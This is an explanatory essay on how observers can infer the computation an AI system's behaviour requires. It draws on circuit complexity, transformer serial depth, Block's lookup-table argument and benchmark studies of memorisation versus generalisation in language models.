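# What computational resources an AI system's behaviour requires, and how to infer them

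## What it means for a behaviour to require computation

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that measures how much time, memory or circuitry a task needs. In recent years researchers have applied its methods to AI systems, especially language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An observer can see such a system's inputs and outputs, but it is harder to establish how much computation the system performs between them and how much of that computation is necessary. Philosophers of mind, complexity theorists, physicists and researchers who study the insides of neural networks disagree about how much of this an observer can infer.

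Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, asked Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle can go with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, the next with any of three, and the last two with each other, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. The model got it right, though it was told to give the number at once, with no working. (The prompt contained the problem five times, which helps a little.) By the model's own estimate, a strong high-school competitor needs three to four minutes for a problem of this kind. The model gets about half of such problems right when it answers this way.

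Two multiplications would have been enough to get 105, but the network must have carried out at least many billions. If the training text contained the problem and its answer, the model could have recalled 105 instead of calculating it. Greenblatt looked for signs of such recall. On well-known competition sets, Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90 per cent without writing out any working, and its score was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which suggests memory. On the set containing the octopus problem, the score fell as the difficulty rose, though Greenblatt still allows that memorised material may have affected the results.

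### Behaviour, and what one can count

Producing a single right answer requires almost no computation, since a machine that prints 105 for every input gets the octopus problem right. It is more useful to ask how much computation a *behaviour* requires. A behaviour is a mapping from a system's inputs to its outputs or, if the system picks among outputs at random (as language models usually do), to a distribution over outputs. The range of inputs is part of what defines a behaviour. Counting the pairings for eight tentacles is one behaviour, counting them for any even number is another, and answering competition problems in general is a far larger one. The model's answer of 105 is only one example of each.

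There are at least five resources to count:

- total operations, meaning every elementary step, wherever it happens;
- serial depth, the number of steps that must come one after another however many processors are available;
- memory, the amount of intermediate material the system holds at once;
- program size, which for a neural network includes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts;
- work done beforehand, such as filling in a table or training a network.

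Total operations and serial depth are the two resources people most often confuse. Two questions in Greenblatt's companion post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, show the difference. The first asks for the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. A system can look up both facts in parallel and then add them. Opus 4.5, answering immediately, was right 128 times out of 128. The second asks for the name of the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. This takes only one more lookup, but that lookup cannot start until the sum is ready, and Opus 4.5 got it wrong all 128 times. The two questions differ much more in how their steps depend on each other than in how many steps they have, though the longer chain may not be the only reason for the failures, since going from a number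 to an element's name could itself be hard for the model.

### The parity of 64 bits

Competition problems are too messy for exact accounting, so parity is a better example. The input is a string of 64 bits, and the output is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. At least three quite different devices have exactly this behaviour.

One device is a lookup table, which stores every possible input with its output. It has 2^64 rows, about 1.8 × 10^19, and the answers alone, at one bit each, take up about 2.3 million terabytes. Using the table means finding the input's row and reading off the bit, without counting any ones. But someone must first fill in the rows, which takes about 585 years at a billion rows a second.

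A second device compares the first two bits of the string and writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, an operation called XOR. It then applies XOR to that result and the third bit, and so on to the end. This takes 63 operations, and each one after the first has to wait for the result of the one before.

The last device pairs off the 64 bits and does 32 XORs at the same time, then 16 on the results, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. This again takes 63 operations, but only six rounds.

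| Device | Operations per answer | Steps in sequence | Working memory besides the input | Stored or wired in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 retrieval | 1 retrieval | none | 2^64 answers |
| Chain | 63 | 63 | 1 bit | one short instruction, repeated |
| Tree | 63 | 6 | up to 32 bits | wiring for 63 gates |

Complexity theorists model the chain and the tree as *circuits*, which are fixed networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that depth is also the time the circuit takes if each gate has its own processor. The paper uses the same tree to measure neural networks, counting a sum of n numbers as depth log₂ n because pairs of numbers can be added at the same time.

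The table needs the least computation if a retrieval counts as one step and the work of filling in the table is not counted. But a circuit made of gates cannot retrieve an entry in one step. It has to use each of the 64 input bits in turn to halve the part of the table that remains, which makes it deeper than the tree, and it is also far larger. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) prove in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* that a circuit able to pick out any entry from any table of N one-bit rows needs at least 2N + log N − 2 gates, which is about 3.7 × 10^19 for 64 address bits. The choice of gates also changes what the other devices require. If only AND, OR and NOT gates are available, and NOT gates are not counted, each XOR takes three gates and the 63 operations become 189. If a gate can take a majority vote over any number of wires, parity needs only a constant number of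 layers however long the string is, which places it in the complexity class TC0.

So parity has no single cost. It has one only after somebody names the resource and the kind of machine.

### Requirement, expenditure and simulation cost

Much of the disagreement about AI systems comes from mixing up three quantities. The *requirement* of a behaviour is the smallest amount of a resource with which a system of a stated kind can produce it. *Usage* is the amount a particular system actually uses. *Simulation usage* is the amount a different machine uses to reproduce that system's behaviour by a given method.

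A model can do a large amount of computation to produce a behaviour that requires very little. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 27 billion weights and does roughly one multiplication with each of them for every word or piece of a word it processes. Greenblatt's wording of the octopus problem is nearly sixty words long, so the model would do well over a trillion multiplications to process it, and about as many to process a shopping list of the same length.

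Simulating a system can also take far more resources than the system itself uses. The tree computes the parity of 64 bits in 63 operations, but a lookup table that reproduces its behaviour needs 2^64 rows. That size comes from using a table, not from parity itself. Conversely, a system can use far more resources than a simulation of it needs. If a billion-weight network were trained only to compute parity, 63 gates could replace it.

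A system can spend less computation than a behaviour requires only if the expenditure and the requirement refer to different resources or different kinds of machine. For example, computing parity requires 189 gates in a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, but a device with XOR gates needs only 63.

The gap between the first two quantities matters when Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a neural network. They take the minimum depth over all circuits that compute the same function, so their definition measures a requirement. Any function has a fairly shallow circuit if the circuit may be a giant lookup table, so they admit only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. They add that it would be unreasonable to deny that a system reasons in long serial chains merely because one could, in principle, cache all its answers. That seems right, because knowing that a shallow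 circuit could produce the same outputs reveals very little about how this system produced them.

Training further complicates measuring the computation a behaviour requires. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes training as a long offline computation that produces a fixed circuit, the weights. Theorists call computation *non-uniform* when it may use a different circuit for each input length and the work of finding those circuits isn't counted. We can choose whether to count the work of training a language model, and the choice changes the total, as it did with the 585 years behind the parity table.

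### Upper and lower bounds

An *upper bound* is an amount of a resource that suffices for a behaviour, and a *lower bound* is an amount below which no system of the kind in question can produce it. One working system is enough to prove an upper bound. For example, the tree computes parity, so depth 6 suffices. A proof of a lower bound has to cover every system of that kind, including those nobody has thought of.

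For parity this is fairly easy. A two-input gate turns at most two wires into one, so getting from 64 wires down to one takes at least 63 gates. After d rounds a wire can depend on at most 2^d inputs, so an output that depends on all 64 needs at least six rounds. The tree therefore uses the fewest possible gates and rounds. The argument takes more care when the gates are AND, OR and NOT. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) reworks a classical proof by Schnorr for this case. Fixing one input bit at a suitable constant and simplifying the circuit removes at least three gates, and the smaller circuit computes the parity of the remaining bits, or its opposite. Repeating this until one bit remains shows that a circuit for n input bits must have at least 3(n − 1) gates, which is 189 for 64 bits. The paper also turns the proof into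 an algorithm that takes any circuit with fewer gates than that and finds a string whose parity the circuit gets wrong.

Parity is unusual because its minimum gate count is known. Shannon showed in 1949 that most behaviours with n input bits need about 2^n/n gates, because there are 2^(2^n) such behaviours and far fewer small circuits. For 64 bits, that is nearly 3 × 10^17 gates. Yet the best lower bounds proved for any explicitly described function are about 5n gates with AND, OR and NOT, and 3.1n if every two-input gate is allowed, which is a few hundred gates at 64 bits. Carmosino and colleagues note that no specific function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, has been proved to need even 10n gates.

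Theorists can prove stronger lower bounds if they restrict the kind of machine or assume unproven conjectures. For circuits of constant depth without majority gates, they have proved lower bounds on size that grow faster than any polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that, under conjectures most theorists believe, some problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including planning in a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, have no circuit of logarithmic depth.

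When a model succeeds at a task, the computation it used is an upper bound on what the task requires after that much training. "It could not have done that without a great deal of reasoning" is a claim about a lower bound, which observed success alone never proves.

### Where a transformer does its computing

Nearly all these language models are *transformers*, and what we can infer about their resources depends on how their parts connect. A transformer breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens. In a typical layer, an operation called *attention* gives each position a weighted sum of information from the positions before it, and a small network then processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute a probability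 for every possible next token. One run from input to next token is called a *forward pass*. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again.

Within a forward pass, information moves only up the stack and from earlier positions to later ones. Layer 3 therefore cannot use a result that first appears in layer 40, at the same position or any later one, unless the model outputs that result as a token and takes it back as input. *Chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before its final answer, lets late results reach the early layers in this way. A model that writes a thousand tokens of working can go through its whole stack a thousand times in sequence, while one that must answer at once has a single pass. For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the *opaque serial depth*, the longest serial computation between points that humans can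 read, at no more than 11,662 elementary steps.

Extra text that the model did not write adds operations and memory, but hardly any serial depth. When Greenblatt repeated each problem five times, or put a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after it, Opus 4.5's score on the competition set rose from 45 to 51 per cent. The added tokens give the network more positions to compute in parallel. But their content does not depend on anything the model has computed, so they cannot carry results from its later layers back to its earlier ones.

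### Five views and four questions

Philosophers and researchers disagree about what an observer can infer from behaviour about the computation behind it. Some philosophers argue that behaviour never reveals the machinery that produces it, since a large enough lookup table, such as the conversation machine Ned Block imagined, would behave just as a thinking being does. Others reply that such a table would be too large to exist physically, and that behaviour does reveal machinery once size is limited. A third view, which draws heavily on the debate over why quantum computers are fast, is that a process does not necessarily require a lot of computation just because simulating it does. Theorists who study transformers start from the architecture, which limits what one forward pass can compute, so a behaviour beyond that limit needs chain of thought or some other help. Some interpretability researchers,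 who study what happens inside trained networks, hold that only looking inside can settle the question.

People who hold these views disagree on four questions. Do the limits theorists have proved apply to the models companies actually train? How much serial computation do those models do without writing out the steps? When a network plays chess well or ends a line on the right rhyme, does it search, meaning that it generates and compares possible future steps before choosing one, or does it use learned shortcuts? And how much of the computation was already done, in training or in producing the data, before anyone asked the model the question?

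## The view that behaviour never reveals the machinery behind it

The table for the parity of 64 bits never counts any ones, but checking its answers can't distinguish it from the tree or the chain. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block applied the same idea to conversation to argue against the view that a system is intelligent if it behaves in the right way. His argument is also the classic reason for doubting that behaviour can reveal the process that produced it.

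### Block's conversation machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block first improves the view he is attacking by dropping the judge. He defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence.

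Block then describes a machine that meets this definition:

1. A typist can produce only so many characters in an hour, so the number of different hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. In some of these conversations, every second sentence is a reasonable reply to what came before. A large and clever team could in principle list them all, perhaps by writing down what one particular person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha, would say.
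3. The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on for an hour.
4. The machine replies sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent according to the definition.
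5. But all it does is look things up. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in the replies is the programmers' own.

Block concludes that the definition is wrong, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He accepts that there is more than one way to produce intelligent behaviour, and would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked differently. He claims only that at least one kind of process, which includes this sort of lookup, does not produce intelligent behaviour.

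He supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both, but he is only copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, we stop taking his play as evidence that he is clever.

The argument does not require that anyone could build the machine. Block discusses an estimate of 10^1500 stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also responds to the objection that the machine can only handle conversations up to a fixed length. He says that people have a limit too, because they die, and that the programmers could prepare for a conversation of any given length.

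*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine is not an example of intelligent behaviour without intelligence.

Block is writing about intelligence, but his machine is also relevant to computation. It computes very little during the conversation, especially in a version that arranges the conversations as a tree and follows one branch for each remark. Sensible replies therefore don't prove that a system is working anything out when it gives them. But the machine needs a vast memory, and somebody had to compose every reply beforehand, so it doesn't prove that conversation takes few resources.

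Block shows that behaviour does not logically guarantee a particular kind of process, which is a weaker claim than that behaviour never reveals the machinery behind it. An observer can have good evidence without a guarantee. Block thinks it absurd to suggest that people work like his machine, and he appeals to experiments in cognitive psychology. Many such experiments measure how long people take and what mistakes they make, which an observer can see from outside.

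### Lookup tables made of circuits

A language model is far too small to store every possible conversation, so some writers on AI safety instead describe it as a lookup table whose entries are small circuits. On this account, training fills the network with a huge number of circuits that each do one job. The circuits overlap in the same weights, so the network can hold more of them than it has neurons. Each circuit is shallow because a forward pass allows only a limited number of steps. The network selects a circuit using text features that it can compute in parallel, and later circuits can build on the tokens produced by earlier ones. Such a model would resemble Block's machine, except that it would retrieve procedures instead of sentences.

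People who hold this view point out that models often try one strategy after another on a hard problem, without making much use of what went wrong the last time. This is an impression from watching models work, and nobody has measured it yet.

Even if a system's circuits are all shallow, it can compute almost anything by combining enough of them. An XOR gate is so shallow that a lookup table with four rows can replace it, but 63 XOR gates in a chain compute the parity of 64 bits. Every digital computer consists of parts this simple. So even if each part of a language model is a small table, the whole model may still carry out a long calculation. To find out whether it can, we would need to know how many parts it can use in sequence, with and without a chain of thought, and how well it selects the next one.

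A defender of the lookup view can reply that 63 XOR gates compute parity only because somebody connected them in the right order. A model that has learned from examples which circuits to combine may fail when a task needs a combination it has not seen, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Rare tasks and difficult tasks

Tom Cunningham proposes a theory of this kind in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft from April 2026. He suggests that a language model succeeds at a task if its training data contain similar enough tasks, and fails otherwise. His reasons are that models have more training data than people do and are worse at generalising from it.

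Cunningham classifies tasks by how difficult they are and how rare they are in the training data. He predicts that rarity is a better guide to success for models than for people. His example is "chmess", chess with slightly different rules. He expects a typical person to be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, and a typical model to be far better at chess, because so much of the model's skill comes from imitation.

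He adds that a model can do a rare task if it can split it into common ones. Few texts ask for both the product of 132 and 832 and the capital of Bolivia, but each question is ordinary on its own. The same idea might explain why models do worse on tasks that take people longer, since a long task has more parts and any of them could be rare. Suppose each part has a 1 per cent chance of being too rare for the model. A task with ten independent parts would then have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such part, and a task with a hundred would have about a 63 per cent chance.

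This addition makes the theory harder to refute. Whenever a model succeeds at something rare, a defender can say that it split the task into common pieces, and any computer program can be split into common pieces if the pieces are small enough. A fair test therefore has to fix a measure of rarity before anyone sees the results. Failure on rare tasks would not prove the theory, because it could have other causes. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions two that researchers have proposed: models may lack an internal model of the world, or habits from predicting the next word may interfere with other tasks.

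Cunningham's theory also differs from Block's argument because its table is compiled from a finite amount of text and therefore has gaps. Block's machine has a sensible reply to every input, so no question could expose it. If a model works like Cunningham's table, its behaviour can reveal this, provided that testers know where to look.

### Predicting a transformer with word counts

The simplest lookup table for language is an n-gram model, which counts how often each word followed a given short sequence in the training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how closely such rules match a transformer's predictions. Nguyen trained a small transformer with 160 million weights on simple children's stories that GPT-4 had written. His rules used up to seven of the preceding tokens, and could keep a token, ignore it or allow any token in its place. For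 instance, after "the tired dog", one rule would look up what followed every three-word sequence that began with "the" and ended with "dog".

This gave 378 different rules. For each prediction in 100 new stories, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule and the transformer assigned the highest probability to the same next token 78 per cent of the time. A similar experiment with a larger model and text from Wikipedia gave 68 per cent.

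These numbers overstate how much the transformer resembles a table, because Nguyen chose the best rule after seeing what the transformer predicted. With so many rules to choose from, one will often fit. When he used a single fixed procedure, which looks up the longest recent sequence that also occurs in the training text, agreement on the children's stories was only 57 per cent. Nguyen also says that his rules describe the predictions without explaining them, and that leading language models clearly go well beyond n-grams.

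### Familiar rules in unfamiliar positions

Researchers can vary how familiar a chess position is while keeping the rules the same. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions had occurred at least 1,000 times each in a database of games between strong players. Another third came from playing 20 random legal moves from the start. For the rest, the researchers put the two kings and up to ten pieces per side on random squares.

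With reasoning at its lowest setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of the common positions, 8.2 per cent of the positions reached by random play and 51.6 per cent of the random arrangements. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 per cent. The Gemini figures are better evidence because the researchers counted an answer as illegal if they couldn't read it as a move, and this happened in 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers overall, against 0.5 per cent of Gemini's. Given these totals, at least a third of Claude's failures on the random arrangements must have been unreadable answers.

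The rules are the same in every position, so a system that had fully learned them should not break them more often when the pieces are in odd places. The higher rate of illegal moves in random positions therefore fits the lookup theory well. The researchers are more cautious about the quality of the legal moves, because the random positions also differ from the common ones in the number and layout of the pieces, and may be harder to play. They had no human players to compare with.

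The lookup theory is harder to reconcile with GPT-5's improvement when it could reason at greater length. Pleiss and colleagues scored moves in hundredths of a pawn lost, with 1,000 for an illegal move. On the random arrangements, moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss from roughly 850 to 299. They stress that it still lost only 12 on the common positions, and that each extra token of reasoning helped less on the random ones. Their suggestion that chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation seems too strong, because GPT-5 cannot have memorised the random positions and yet played them much better when it reasoned for longer.

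Language models are also weaker at ordinary chess than Cunningham assumes in the example. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that many of the models it tested could not consistently beat an opponent that moves at random, even though chess is one of the most written-about games.

### Rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 programming problems in common languages and in five very rare ones. Each rare language can express any program that Python can, and the models were given the documentation. The researchers estimated a language's rarity from the number of public projects tagged with its name on the code-sharing site GitHub. The table shows the best score that any model reached with any method tested, including one that let a model see its errors and correct its program.

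| Language | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

In the rare languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set. Including three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. Cunningham's theory predicts the gap between Python and the rare languages, but these languages were also designed to be difficult. Brainfuck has eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Among the five, rarity is a poor guide to the scores. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, but it has the highest score and Whitespace has the lowest.

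Similarity to a common language may matter more than the number of projects. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study of rare languages derived from Python. In that study, adding examples to the prompt raised scores on one of these languages from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent.

Other tests of programming suggest that neither a language's rarity nor a task's difficulty is enough to predict reliably where models fail. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found no positive correlation between a language's popularity and models' scores. However, its example is a small model that scored slightly higher in PHP (7.5 per cent) than in Java (7.1 per cent) when given fifteen attempts, and PHP is also widely used. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found that code complexity alone could not explain which tasks models fail. Some failures came from vague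 instructions combined with overly strict tests.

### Invented games

Cunningham's prediction compares models with people, so testing it requires human players. An informal blog post, *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, included them. Its author expected models to do worse at newly invented games than at classic ones, because they could not have memorised any strategies. GPT-5 scored 13 points across chess, Go and four-in-a-row, and 14 across three invented games, one of them a variant of chess. The human players scored 14 on the classic games and 9.5 on the invented ones. On these numbers, unfamiliar rules hurt the people more than the model, which is the reverse of what Cunningham predicts.

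The test is too small to be strong evidence. The totals are consistent with a single match between each pair of players at each game, and most of GPT-5's opponents were older language models. If all the models got worse at the new games by a similar amount, GPT-5 would still have beaten the others.

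## The view that behaviour reveals machinery once size is limited

Block's argument requires only that a lookup table be logically possible, but anyone who studies a real system knows roughly how big it is. Several computer scientists have argued that knowing the system's size rules out a lookup table. Others hope that behaviour and a size limit together can reveal more, such as a model of the world or a planning process.

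### How long a table could keep talking

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is logically possible and asks how long a Turing test it could pass in our universe. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another by answering random questions, with a small and known chance of error. Suppose a prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, scrambles its labels and asks which one it was. The prover can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2^k. Shieber treats this as an analogy for the Turing test and does not claim that the test is an interactive proof in the mathematical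 sense.

He first uses random questions to infer a general ability from a sample of conversations. A judge picks k series of remarks at random from all possible series, and the machine replies sensibly to more than 75 per cent of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible series, the chance of this result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

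Then he works out how much storage a table with that ability would need:

1. If the smallest volume that physics allows could hold one bit, the observable universe would hold fewer than 10^184 bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10^200.
2. The number of possible conversations doubles with every extra bit of information in them, so a table of 10^200 bits runs out after about log₂ 10^200 bits, which he puts at 670.
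3. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. So 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

The answer barely changes if the physics is wrong, because it depends only on the logarithm of the storage. Even with 10^1200 bits, the table would run out within five minutes. Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would let his machine fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to work on quantum gravity, the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

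*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) adds that the machine has to reach its stored replies in time. If its memory were billions of light years across, signals from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. Accounting for this delay cuts the longest possible test from about 37 seconds to 27, and the limit based on surface area cuts it to 18. Because of the speed of light, the limit also doesn't depend on the age of the universe. The paper also considers a more realistic machine, a ball of storage one mile in radius with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, which would run out after 5.6 seconds.

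These figures assume that the machine cannot predict the questions and gets no outside help. Shieber points out that a transcript proves nothing to a third party, since somebody may have chosen questions that suit the machine. A size limit also doesn't rule out a machine that passes each question to a person, as Block's chess player passed moves between two grandmasters. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection to the Turing test, and some other objection might still succeed.

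### Adding twenty numbers

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but writes fluent Chinese replies by following instructions in a book. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, asks what such a book would have to contain. He uses arithmetic instead of conversation, which is hard to analyse because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. In his version, a person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum.

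Book A is a lookup table with an entry for every possible list of twenty numbers. Each number has 10^10 possible values, so the table needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10^100, well above the usual estimate of about 10^80. Even with that many atoms, each would have to store 10^100 entries. A partial table hardly helps, because 10^20 entries would cover only one list in 10^180.

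Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains the sums of all pairs of single digits, with instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. The problem has ten columns of twenty digits, and adding each digit to a running total takes three look-ups, so the sum takes 600 look-ups.

Levesque also describes Book C, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. He thinks this much storage is at the limit of what people can build.

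| Book | Stored sums | Look-ups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^200 | 1 |
| C | 10^20 | about 20, plus the carries |
| B | 100 | 600 |

Levesque says that someone who has memorised Book B can add, even if they have never heard of addition. He says the same of Book C, which treats each ten-digit number as a single digit in a very large base. Since the full table is impossible, any workable book must split the numbers into parts and combine partial results, and he would call any such procedure addition. Whether it counts as addition depends partly on how broadly one uses the word. His conclusion about Chinese is weaker still, because it assumes that conversation is at least as hard to fake as a sum.

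Book A is still impossible, though, and that makes testing easy. If a machine that people could build gives the right sum for one randomly drawn list, it almost certainly did not look up the whole answer. Its table would have practically no chance of including that list, and even the best blind guess would be right only about once in thirty billion tries.

### Compression is weaker than understanding

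Complexity theorists put the same point in terms of growth. If each of the twenty numbers gets one more digit, the table becomes 10^20 times larger, while Book B needs only 60 more look-ups. A table's size grows exponentially with the length of the input, but the work in Book B grows linearly. Better hardware can make up for a constant factor, but exponential growth soon overtakes any improvement.

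Many of Searle's critics say that his story misleads us because we picture a simple process, such as looking up replies in a giant table. If a compact program could converse as well as a person, they argue, the natural explanation for how it managed with so little storage would be that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, a giant table would not have a mind, but a compact program with exactly the same behaviour would.

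However, the size limit by itself proves only that the system compresses the table. It has no room to store every row, so it must exploit some regularity in how outputs depend on inputs. The table's size tells us little about that regularity. A table for the last digit of the sum also has 10^200 rows, but a program needs only the last digit of each number to compute it. As with parity, an enormous table does not mean that the behaviour needs much computation.

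Showing that a compact program must understand or search would require proving that no simpler program produces the same behaviour. That is a lower bound, and theorists cannot prove strong lower bounds even for precisely defined problems. No one can prove the opposite claim either, that every program able to pass a long Turing test must be nearly as large as the table. Searle's critics may have the best explanation of how a compact program could converse, but they haven't proved it.

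### Ruling out a table by counting

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how many correct answers an observer needs to rule out that a program of known length is a lookup table. A table must contain every tested input and its output, so it grows with the number of tests, while a program that adds 1 to any number stays the same length.

Harwood lets the table use the best possible code for its entries. Suppose there are m entries in total, counting inputs and outputs, and that entry i occurs n_i times. The best code gives common entries short codewords and uses log₂(m/n_i) bits for entry i. The table's length is therefore at least

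L_min = Σ n_i log₂(m/n_i).

This equals m times the entropy of the entries, a standard measure of how varied they are. For example, a table that pairs each of the eight three-bit strings with the word "odd" or "even" for its parity has 16 entries. Each string occurs once and needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits, for a total of 32 bits. Each word occurs four times and needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits per occurrence, which adds 16 bits. The table needs at least 48 bits, so a 40-bit program that gets all eight right cannot be a table of this kind.

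Harwood's own example is a program of one million bits that adds a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If every input and output is different, about 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. He advises choosing inputs that should give varied outputs, which rule out a table sooner because they take up more room in it.

The formula applies only to tables that write out both the inputs and the outputs. If the eight strings are in numerical order, a table can leave them out and store only the answers at one bit each, which takes 8 bits rather than the supposed minimum of 48. One commenter on the post similarly objected that a program might scramble its input into a short index and then look that up. Harwood replied that such a program is more than a table, since it computes the index first. He agreed that the number of different outputs limits what one can conclude if the aim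 is to rule out tables *anywhere* inside a program.

Another commenter argued that knowing a program isn't a table matters much less than knowing which algorithm it uses. Harwood replies that whether a program is a table affects what it will do with untested inputs. A table with fewer rows than there are possible inputs must fail on some of them.

This way of counting is impractical for a large network. If each of Gemma 3 27B's 27 billion weights takes 16 bits, the formula requires more than six billion different correct answers. Random sampling needs far fewer, as the single sum showed, because Shieber and Levesque accept a tiny chance of error, which Harwood does not. But sampling only works if the questions are random. A model may have memorised a published test of a few thousand questions, in which case a perfect score is no evidence that it can answer others.

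### Reading memory off behaviour

For devices that read their input one symbol at a time, behaviour reveals exactly how much memory is necessary. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved this in the late 1950s. Suppose a device must decide, after each symbol, whether the string so far belongs to some set. Two strings are equivalent if, whenever the same continuation is added to both, the resulting strings are either both in the set or both outside it. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that the smallest device has exactly one memory state for each class of equivalent strings. If there are infinitely many classes, no device with finite memory can decide which strings belong to the set.

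A lift in a five-floor building starts on floor 1 and moves up (U) or down (D) one floor at a time. A sequence of moves is legal if it never takes the lift below floor 1 or above floor 5.

- U and UUD are equivalent. Both leave the lift on floor 2, so exactly the same moves can follow.
- U and UU are not equivalent. UUU is legal after U, because it takes the lift from floor 2 to floor 5, but it is illegal after UU.
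- The same trick separates any two floors, since a long enough climb is legal from the lower one and illegal from the higher one.
- All sequences that have already left the building are equivalent, because nothing can make them legal again.

There are six classes, one for each of the five floors and one for illegal sequences. Any device that always answers correctly needs at least six states, or three bits of memory. If a device were in the same state after U and after UU, it would give the same answer when UUU followed either one, and that answer would be wrong in one of the two cases. Six states are also enough, because a device with one state per class can always answer correctly.

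An observer can use this on a real device without seeing all of its behaviour. Suppose she can restart it and finds six histories such that, for any two of them, some identical sequence of further inputs leads to different behaviour. She has then proved that the device has at least six states, but only that it distinguishes these histories. Its states need not resemble floor numbers, and it need not plan where to go.

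Transformers complicate this because attention lets them access earlier positions instead of carrying everything forward in a small memory. A transformer could therefore recompute the lift's floor at every step. For such a model, the theorem shows which distinctions the outputs must respect, but not that the model keeps a running record of the floor.

### Maps that do not fit together

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) used the theorem to test sequence models. Researchers had often tested these models by checking whether each predicted next step was legal, but that test is too easy. For the lift in a building with 100 floors, a program that always answers that both moves are legal would be right about 99 per cent of the time on a long random ride, even though it never keeps track of the floor.

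They therefore checked whether the model allows the same continuations after histories that lead to the same state, and whether it allows the continuations that separate histories that lead to different states. The program for the 100-floor lift passes the first check perfectly but fails the second, because it treats all histories alike.

In their best-known experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns and were good at finding routes. But they often treated two routes to the same junction as if they led to different places, or failed to distinguish routes that ended at different junctions. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets that could not physically exist. The models also performed badly when forced to make detours, though one trained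 on random walks did better than those trained on efficient routes.

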